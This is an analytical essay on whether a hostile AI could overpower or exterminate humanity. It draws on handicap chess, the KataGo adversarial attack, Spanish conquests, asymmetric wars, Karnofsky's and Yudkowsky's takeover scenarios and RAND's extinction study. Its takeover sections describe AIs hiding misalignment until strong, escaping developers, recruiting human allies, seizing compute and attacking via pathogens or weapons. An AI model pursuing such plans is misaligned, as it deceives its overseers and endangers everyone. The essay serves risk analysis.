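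That logical point still holds after the later matches, since humans can still beat Leela with a large enough handicap, but the handicap they need has grown a lot. An amateur rated 1,100 could beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. By late 2025, a human had to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with Leela at the same handicap in fast games. An estimate of the lead people need over an AI would have been much too low if it had been based on titotal's games. Estimates based on today's AI systems could also be too low, because nobody has trained these systems to overpower people from a weak position.

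titotal admits that the experiment says very little about how large a lead people would need in a real conflict. Hidden information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, and chess has none of them. On the other hand, if people discovered a hostile AI early, their lead could be far larger than a queen.

Commenters on the post doubt that people would discover a hostile AI early. Chess players know when the game has started and can see that a queen is missing, but a hostile AI could behave well until it was strong, so detecting it would itself require outwitting it. Another commenter points out that strategy games often give the computer large extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and good human players still win. Against a superintelligence, people might be in the computer's position, losing to a more skilled opponent despite having more resources.

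### A hidden weakness in a Go program

Extra pieces help a weaker player against any opponent, while knowing about a hidden weakness helps only against opponents who have it. A player with that knowledge can win despite being much worse at the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be a difficult target because it was far better than any human and had learned by playing against itself, so it should already have encountered and corrected any easily found flaw.

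They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. A program like KataGo normally plans ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. They did not train KataGo on these games.

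The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. But this worked only when KataGo used little or no search, which limits it to the level of a very strong human.

The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented the premature passes, and trained a new adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary still won 95.7 per cent of games. Against the original KataGo with ten million steps per move, it won 72 per cent. Training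 the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Yet amateur Go players can beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats any amateur. No set of ratings can rank all three consistently. The adversary's score of 95.7 per cent against KataGo would place it about 540 Elo points above KataGo, and the amateurs would have to be higher still.

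Human experts also learned the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. The adversary had never trained against some of these programs, but its attack worked on them too.

The flaw was difficult to repair. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically against their attack. Tom Tseng, one of the team, and other researchers then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made positions that contained the trap, repeated rounds of training between attacker and defender, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. These results are from 2022 to 2024, and a later program might not have the flaw.

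### Free trials against a fixed opponent

The Go researchers had an advantage that people fighting a superintelligence might lack. They could run their own copy of KataGo as often as they liked, show it any position and see how it responded, and losing did them no harm. They needed the network to stay the same while they practised, though they could succeed without inspecting the numbers inside it.

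Humans who beat the chess bots also often had many attempts. Kaufman reports that after an upgrade, the knight-odds bot lost only two of nearly 1,700 games, not counting three it lost on time because of crashes and reboots. One of the two winners was a grandmaster who played almost forty fast games before winning one. Xiong had a losing record on his first day. The post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a player who returned to the bot after an earlier struggle and beat it with an opening line about 250 years old.

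titotal's rook games show how much this matters. With a 2 per cent chance of winning each game, the chance of at least one win in 50 games is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. An amateur who can afford to lose 49 times has a good chance of beating Stockfish once. If the first loss is permanent, the chance is 2 per cent.

People might get their free trials before an AI escaped, while its developers could still run copies of it and probe them for flaws. These trials would be much less useful if the AI recognised the tests and hid its behaviour, or if it continued to learn after its escape. An AI could also practise on people. Leela's developers already do something similar when they tune the bots against imitations of human grandmasters. An AI trained on a large share of human writing might have a decent model of how governments and companies react, and these institutions often change slowly,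 which makes them more like a fixed opponent.

Finding an opponent's weakness isn't enough if the opponent can avoid situations that expose it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that Stockfish understands some positions less well than humans do. Stockfish still beats them because they can rarely reach those positions before losing.

### Small forces that conquered empires

War allows deception, alliances and new weapons, so it is in some ways a better comparison than a board game. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known historical argument in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, that small forces have quickly conquered large parts of the world with only moderate advantages in technology and strategy.

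Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca in 1511 with roughly 1,200 men. Malacca and a few other captured ports gave Portugal a powerful hold on Indian Ocean trade. Like these invaders, the AI arrives with few resources in a world where others hold nearly all the power. Sotos thought this imbalance would protect people.

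Kokotajlo is mainly interested in how modest the invaders' advantage looked. Like their opponents, most of the Spaniards fought on foot with hand weapons and shields. They had some cannon and horses, but nothing like a machine gun. Yet Cortés won seven battles against forces five to fifty times the size of his own before he first reached the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo concludes that people who picture an AI with slightly better drones and rockets probably underestimate what it could do with them.

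Critics reply that the Spanish advantage was larger than it looked, because the Aztecs had no steel and their obsidian blades shattered against it. They also give three reasons not to treat the conquests as the work of a few hundred men.

The first concerns local allies. Cortés passed through the territory of Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs that could have destroyed his force in several days of attacks. He formed an alliance with Tlaxcala, and most of the army that later besieged the Aztec capital was indigenous. So 500 Spaniards did not defeat an empire by themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because a newcomer with few soldiers was able to recruit other people's. A government might similarly accept an AI's offer of help against another government.

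The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege, and epidemics had probably struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived. An army can break after losing even a quarter of its members, and these epidemics may have killed a larger share of the population. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had won battles, gained allies and received tribute from the Aztecs before any epidemic. That is good evidence that Cortés would have got far without smallpox, but not that he would have conquered the empire.

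The remaining objection is that famous conquests are a biased sample. For example, Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received while trying to found a colony in Florida, and few people cite his expedition as a precedent. Kokotajlo guesses that there were one or two failures for every success of similar size, which would mean that between a third and a half of such expeditions succeeded. He adds that the two largest American empires both fell at the first attempt. Nobody in this exchange had counted all the expeditions, so the guess could be quite wrong. But even a one-in-ten success rate would be too high for a world that might face several hostile AIs.

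Both sides in the conquests were human, so we can learn more from them about the effects of weapons, experience and circumstances than about those of intelligence. But they show that the side with more soldiers and land can lose before using most of them. The Incas eventually learned how to fight the Spaniards. In 1536 they trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges, where horses were of little use, and destroyed them with falling rocks. But by then the Spaniards had held the Inca capital for more than two years, and had allies in Peru and reinforcements on the way.

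### Weaker sides that won

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was far stronger, measured by its population and armed forces, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). The weaker side won about 29 per cent of them. Its share of wins rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55 per cent after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the pattern to how the two sides' strategies interact. If both use the same general approach, such as meeting in open battle, the stronger side can use its full strength and usually wins. A strong side that expects open battle but faces guerrillas may spend years without a decisive fight, until the war becomes too unpopular at home to continue. The weaker side won about 63 per cent of the wars in which the approaches differed and about 24 per cent of those in which they matched.

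Something similar happens in handicap chess. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur, gives the moves of three fast games he played against Leela, which started without a rook. He blocked the position with pawns, shuffled his pieces and drew all three. Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, had just lost seven of his fourteen games against the same bot. Restrepo avoided the complicated fights that Leela usually wins, though the bot also tends to accept draws when it is behind.

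Arreguín-Toft defines the weaker side as the one with fewer people and soldiers, which at the start of a conflict would be the AI. The 29 per cent therefore shouldn't be read as humanity's chance against a superintelligence. The AI could use the strategy that has worked for weaker sides, which is to hide, avoid open battle and wait for the opponent to tire, while people, as the stronger side, would have elections to hold and economies to run.

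If the AI later became the stronger side, people could fight as guerrillas. But strong countries that lost such wars usually did so because they decided that victory was not worth the sacrifice. France, for example, could leave Algeria without threatening its own survival. An AI has no voters to lose patience, and if it needed the same land and power stations as people did, it would have nowhere to withdraw to. Guerrillas might still delay it, which would help if it gave other people time to find something that worked.

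### When a weakness decides the contest

The weaker side has to find its opponent's weakness in time to use it. The Go researchers had no deadline, but the Incas learned how to defeat cavalry too late, after the Spaniards were established. It is therefore better to look for an AI's weaknesses before any conflict, while people still control the system and a failed experiment does little harm.

They must also be able to use the weakness repeatedly, because a single success may not end the conflict. Suppose a hostile AI ran as 50 copies, and people had a method that, like the ring attack, worked 95.7 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 50 copies without a failure would be 0.957^50, or about 11 per cent. Real copies would share most of their flaws, so the attempts would not be independent. The method might work on nearly every copy, but if it failed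 against one, it might fail against them all.

The weaker side must also exploit the weakness before the opponent repairs it. Leela's developers needed nine months to turn a clear loss at knight odds into a clear win, while the flaw in KataGo remained after several deliberate attempts to remove it. A superintelligence might repair its mistakes much faster than human programmers repair theirs, but it could not remove a physical dependence just by thinking. An AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power stations will have that weakness until it has built or seized its own supply.

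## What an AI would have to do to overpower humanity

An AI that depended on human-run power stations could not openly attack people until they were unable to stop it. There are two main accounts of how it might reach that position. Bostrom, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, describe an AI so much better than people at strategy and invention that they could not effectively oppose it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, describes AIs that are no cleverer than capable people but win because there are hundreds of millions of them acting together.

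### Winning by invention

Bostrom's account starts from abilities he calls "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky lists them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the AI can do research on better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money and plan better than any human. It can also design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to defeat armies. Money and stolen access support its research, research improves its other abilities, and good planning keeps it from trying anything that people could detect and stop. By the time it acts openly, it already has a decisive strategic advantage.

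The argument depends heavily on the research. A small lead over rivals is worth little unless it grows, and this one is supposed to grow because each improvement makes the next one easier. Katja Grace objects, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology without causing explosive growth. Anyone who is confident that an AI would gain a decisive advantage this way needs evidence that the loop is fast, not just that it exists.

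"We'd Lose" is Yudkowsky and Soares's title for Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which covers a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The book relies on an analogy with chess, with Stockfish as the unbeatable player. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they add that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be enough to win, because groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small advantages in technology and planning. The Spanish conquests are one example.

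Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of the AI's power to come from new technology, especially very small machines. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on the book's website, points out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution produced them by accumulating accidents, so they treat biology as a lower bound on what a good designer could build. Malo Bourgon of MIRI similarly argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a system as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and that these would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else.

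Algae show that such machines are possible, but not how long it would take to invent new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that as a separate question, and one of their examples shows how long the delay can be. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit in a speck of material barely visible to the eye. He was right about the physics, but despite great progress, engineers still haven't quite managed it.

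Some versions of the argument don't rely on unknown technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, claims that an AI restricted to plans people can understand would still win. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, examines a similar idea after finding that writers on AI risk often assert the AI's victory without much detail. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and persuasive ability beyond that of the best human con artist, which leaves a hostile AI with speed, a perfect memory and superior planning.

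To picture such an AI, Nintil imagines a company the size of Google whose employees can share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than anyone else. Nintil concludes that it could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". This is weaker than Mowshowitz's claim, because people might not allow it enough time. But it shows that rejecting the more exotic inventions does not rule out the danger.

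### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's AIs can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He takes his figures, with some adjustments, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations while running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

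10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly grow from there to billions, because they could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

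The estimate of 300 million copies is rough. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy is about ten times higher, which alone would reduce the number to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all of her central assumptions would raise the total but also push back the arrival of the first such AI. He also assumes that a single enormous training run produces one system, which he acknowledges is a simplification, and he leaves out practical limits such as memory and electricity. Still, even 30 million skilled workers would far outnumber any company's workforce.

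A large population of AIs is dangerous in this way only if its members work together against people. Karnofsky assumes this rather than arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win. Grace points out that the answer depends on how much of the AIs' work serves their own goals, and how much of that goes towards taking power. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of 300 million copies were hostile and could each spend a tenth of their time plotting unnoticed. Their combined effort would equal that of 300,000 full-time plotters, which would be a very serious conspiracy but not a rival civilisation.

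Other AIs might also resist. A commenter on Understanding AI expects that when a superintelligence arrives, there will already be many AIs with different levels of power, and the easy security flaws will be gone. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about a single dangerous AI. He thinks it fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

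Even a huge population of AIs would be vulnerable if most of it ran in a few places that people could attack or shut down. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run computers, do research and build equipment. The AIs might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them. They might deceive a company into thinking that its AIs were working for it, or offer a government something in return for protection. A headquarters with enough weapons and human allies might deter attack, as many small countries do today.

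Limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few human-level AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. One escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more computers to run more copies, with few competitors for the hardware.

### What intelligence does not supply

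Grace thinks people often mistake a society's achievements for an individual's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons by itself than a hundred thousand people could together.

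This is a good objection to the idea that a single, slightly superhuman AI would soon have a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers by thousands to one. Grace herself allows that an entity the size of a society could achieve what a society can. The objection also doesn't rule out a decisive advantage for a vastly superhuman AI, since nobody has seen what a mind that far beyond von Neumann's could do.

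Grace's other point, that people get most of their power from their position in society, applies to both accounts. People own property, earn wages, vote, hold jobs and have other people's trust. An AI might have none of this. If its owners sell its work, they receive the money and the AI gains little. Among people, intelligence seems to be a modest advantage. According to figures Grace cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

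The figures for IQ cover a narrow range of minds, and a superintelligence would be far outside it. Grace responds that the range is wider than it looks, because in chess the gap between mediocre and excellent human players is large compared with the gap between random play and a mediocre player. She also distinguishes two claims: that whoever has more power now will tend to gain still more, and that whoever has more intelligence will eventually gain more power, even if an opponent starts with more of everything else. The first claim favours people, who would have more power at the start of a conflict. The case for the AI winning depends on the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

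But an AI might get around its lack of legal standing. Karnofsky notes that nobody has to appear in person to rent computers, and that human allies could sign contracts. Nintil imagines an AI running a company as a reclusive founder whom the staff never meet. Such schemes would give the AI some of the powers that Grace thinks people might withhold. They would also leave records of payments, employees and purchases, and Nintil expects someone would eventually notice a factory full of very capable robots.

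Grace also asks why corporations haven't already taken over. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and seek power in ways that often conflict with the public interest, yet few people regard them as a threat to humanity's survival. Nintil's imaginary company suggests one answer, which is that real companies consist of people, who need meetings to coordinate, forget things, quarrel and sometimes report wrongdoing. An AI organisation could lack most of these restraints.

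Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that slightly different versions of the argument avoid them. One such version considers a large population of AIs instead of one clever AI. Grace considers the risk to humanity's existence a reasonable concern, but does not see how to conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

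### How far ahead an AI could plan

A takeover plan would have to work in a world that is hard to predict. Nintil quotes a writer who imagines an AI throwing cupcakes at a puppy to set off a series of apparent accidents that starts a civil war in Brazil. Nintil doubts that anything could model the world accurately enough to do this on purpose. Even Hitler's rise, sometimes cited to show the power of persuasion, depended on German anger after the First World War, and mistakes or better moves by an opponent could have stopped it.

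Greater intelligence does not always let an AI predict much further ahead. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubled every two days, for example, measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

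The AI might not need such long forecasts. A pilot can land in gusty wind without predicting each gust, by watching the aircraft and correcting its course. An AI could similarly adjust its plans as events unfolded, and its speed would help. It would also only need to outperform its opponents. Nintil quotes the writer Gwern, who notes that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second.

These points changed Nintil's earlier view that limits on prediction would keep AI from being very dangerous. Nintil concluded that an AI that acted quickly and planned superbly could be dangerous despite those limits. The limits are still evidence against scenarios in which an AI arranges years of human behaviour in advance.

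### Waiting for experiments

Developing new machines takes physical work as well as thought. Nintil discusses the blogger Curtis Yarvin's argument that rocket engineers still need test stands because no simulation reliably matches what a real engine does. An AI inventing a new kind of weapon would therefore need somewhere to build and test it. Nintil finds this reasonable but not conclusive, since engineering simulations could improve.

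Molecular machines might need even more testing. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* grants that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit that works the first time. But engineers can do this because they already know very precisely how each chip behaves, and nanomachines have no such well-studied parts. *Contra EY* adds that until the AI has built its own machines, it has to rely on imperfect humans to do its research in the physical world.

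Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse reduces the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. In general, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

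1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so the trip is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much fast thinking could speed up research. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that thinking takes up 90 per cent of a ten-year weapons project and experiments take up the rest. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish in about a year, almost all of it spent on experiments. People might discover the project in that time, but a year would be alarmingly short for developing a new class of weapon.

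Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would also find ways to shorten the experiments. It could reinterpret existing data, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device designed to work whichever of several theories is correct. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget after its methods and equipment improved. But the project was planned to take 15 years, so it still took 13 with those improvements. This is evidence that clever people can reduce a bottleneck, but much weaker evidence that a bottleneck would nearly disappear.

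Their example of Albert Einstein is stronger. Einstein published general relativity years before astronomers tested it with new observations, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. A sufficiently good thinker could have known that the theory was right without waiting for those tests. An AI might likewise learn a lot from old data. But building a working machine involves many details of materials and manufacture that people may never have recorded, in which case the AI would have no old data to reinterpret.

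### Checkpoints on the way

An essay in the magazine Noema argues that if an AI needs people, factories and weapons, it might have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. The three it names are independence from human labour, an economy that runs without people, and access to weapons. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies to this argument.

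The main difficulty is that a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it in time and are able and willing to act. Karnofsky gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen. He expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well in the meantime, much as a population planning a revolution avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Their headquarters might officially belong to humans. If he is right, nobody would announce that society had reached a checkpoint, and each further step towards automation would look like good business.

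The dependence on human labour is perhaps the strongest of the three checkpoints, but it protects people's lives better than their control. An AI that needed workers to run power stations would have a reason not to kill them, but it could still try to rule them. Nintil argues that an AI that still relied on people would be more likely to threaten an attack with weapons of mass destruction than to carry one out. It might not even make the threat, since that could reveal its existence.

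An automated economy would probably take a long time to build. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. If they are right, people will have years to notice that AI is taking over essential work. The extra time is useful only if people can still reverse the process, which becomes harder as firms lose the staff who can do the work without AI.

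An AI might gain access to weapons sooner. Nintil suggests that an arms race could put parts of the armed forces under the control of specialised AI systems long before general AI arrives, and that hacking a robot army might be easier than manipulating a human one. Many critical systems, including the controls of nuclear power stations, are generally not connected to the internet, which makes them harder to attack. However, the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers in Iran's nuclear programme on USB drives and damaged equipment there.

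Nintil proposes another checkpoint, the large data centres that an advanced AI would need. Personal computers have too little memory to run a very large model, so an escaping AI would have few places to run, and a few companies could block much of its spread by securing their machines. Reviewers of the essay disagreed. Shulman thought that an AI could secretly seize part of a data centre's capacity, and others said that compression might make models small enough to run elsewhere. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is another reason not to rely on this checkpoint without much better security.

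### One route or several

Kraus's point that a takeover requires many successes suggests multiplying their probabilities. As an illustration, suppose that an AI has to complete five steps: escape its developers' control, secure computers, recruit helpers, obtain weapons and overcome the remaining resistance. Suppose also that it has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step if it has completed the ones before. Its chance of completing all five is

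0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

Five likely steps therefore make a plan that fails about 41 per cent of the time. But if the AI can make three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.59)^3 ≈ 0.93.

This second figure assumes that people don't notice failures and so do nothing to prevent the next attempt. If every failure led people to stop the AI for good, its chance of success would stay at 59 per cent. If each failure had a 50 per cent chance of leading people to stop it for good, its chance of success would be about 74 per cent.

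Alternative routes have a similar effect. If the AI had two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, it would fail at a given step only 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing all five steps in a single attempt would then be about 95 per cent. Sceptics can therefore greatly underestimate the danger if they multiply the probabilities of clearing each obstacle as if the AI had only one route and one try.

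The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, the AI would succeed about 3 per cent of the time in one attempt and about 9 per cent in three. The attempts would also not be independent, because a flaw in the AI's understanding of people might ruin all of them, and a hidden weakness in human defences might help all of them. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the calculation is more useful for showing what an estimate depends on than for producing one.

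The opposite mistake is to assume that a superintelligence will find a way around every obstacle, which would make studying its options pointless. Nintil objects to this view. The air conditioner example depends on physics that people in the past did not know, whereas people today know most of the physical laws that matter in ordinary life. They may fail to guess an AI's exact plan, but they can expect it to seek computers, money, helpers and eventually robots.

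Nintil considers surprises more plausible in software. In 2021 researchers examined an attack that took over phones by exploiting an obscure image format, and found that the attack's makers had built a small working computer inside the program that read the image. An AI could search for tricks like this very quickly because it can test them on a computer. A trick that involves unfamiliar materials or a new factory takes longer because it requires deliveries, construction and physical tests, and people may discover it in the meantime.

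## How far mass harm falls short of extinction or takeover

An AI could kill millions of people with one successful attack, but killing everyone would require it to succeed in every inhabited place, including the places people fled to once they knew what was happening. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review of the possible causes, nearly everyone would have to die across the wide range of environments people live in, and the survivors would have to be unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

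Sceptics infer that a hostile AI would be able to cause mass harm well before it could defeat humanity, and that people could use the time in between to stop it.

### Counting the survivors

If a share *d* of *N* people die, the number of survivors is

*N*(1 − *d*).

If a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people, 820,000 would survive. A death rate of 99.999 per cent would leave 82,000, and 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,200. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes a similar calculation in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

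A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the people it infected would kill that share of the population only if it infected everybody. If it missed 1 per cent of the population, 82 million people would escape infection, about a hundred times as many as would survive it. An attacker would therefore have more trouble with people it could not reach than with people who recovered.

The number of survivors isn't all that matters, because 820,000 people scattered in small groups could be worse off than 8,200 living together on good farmland. Survivors would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to Vermeer and his colleagues in the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

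### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then tries to disprove it. The report considers only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and does not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

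They looked first at nuclear war. A government might give an AI a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons, or an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or seize the weapons itself. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter that followed. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Less ash could still be deadly, but people have options the dinosaurs lacked, such as storing food and relocating. The report found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons under existing constraints.

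The findings on pathogens were less reassuring. Vermeer thinks it would probably be possible to design diseases that together killed almost everyone they infected. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves, which would require human helpers or capable robots. The epidemic would also be killing the people who kept the AI's power stations and computers running. The team could not rule out extinction by this route, but could not tell whether it was likely.

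The third case was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a "true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the team's hypothesis. The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help to bring about this scenario, although it is the clearest route to extinction the team found.

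Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of killing everyone;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection until it was too late;
4. the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

In Scientific American, Vermeer says that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four abilities. That may be too strong, because the gases in the geoengineering case would keep warming the planet after the AI stopped running. An AI indifferent to its own survival might therefore not need the fourth ability. The other three would still be very demanding, since industrial production on that scale is difficult to hide.

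Vermeer describes each scenario as immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident. He also considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but he doesn't rule it out.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that people chose for it. One commenter replies that the AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should give an example of a strategy that would work. The reply is reasonable for known methods, and RAND's results are good evidence about those methods used one at a time. The results are weaker evidence about unknown methods or combinations, and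 RAND accepts in its report that a capable attacker might use several methods together so that no single one had to kill everyone.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurately predicting near-term events. For AI, the organisers asked separately about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period and about extinction, which they defined as a population below 5,000.

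The table uses the median forecasts for 2100 from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, which gives a rough idea of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe would be to end in extinction.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
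| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe would probably stop short of extinction, which supports the sceptics. But the superforecasters' figures imply that a catastrophe caused by AI is about ten times more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that a hostile AI could hunt down the survivors. Some participants doubted that it would, because millions of people live in remote places and killing them all would take a lot of resources.

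Superforecasters also expected the gap to narrow over time. The same division gives 1 per cent for their 2030 estimates, 4 per cent for 2050 and 18 per cent for 2100. This would fit the idea that more capable AI systems would be better able to go from causing mass harm to causing extinction, though the forecasters may have had other reasons.

These small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is worded. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) notes that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters. If wording affected the extinction estimates more than the catastrophe estimates, the ratios in the table would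 be wrong.

The superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with the results language models later achieved on three tests. The superforecasters had given those results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, while the experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Some of the low estimates of extinction caused by AI probably came from expecting weaker systems, although forecasters who misjudged the speed of progress could still be right about how hard extinction is. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070.

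The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI catastrophe again in May and June 2026 and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 per cent chance if progress up to 2030 was slow and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. The published forecasts do not include a matching estimate for extinction, so they update only the catastrophe side of the comparison.

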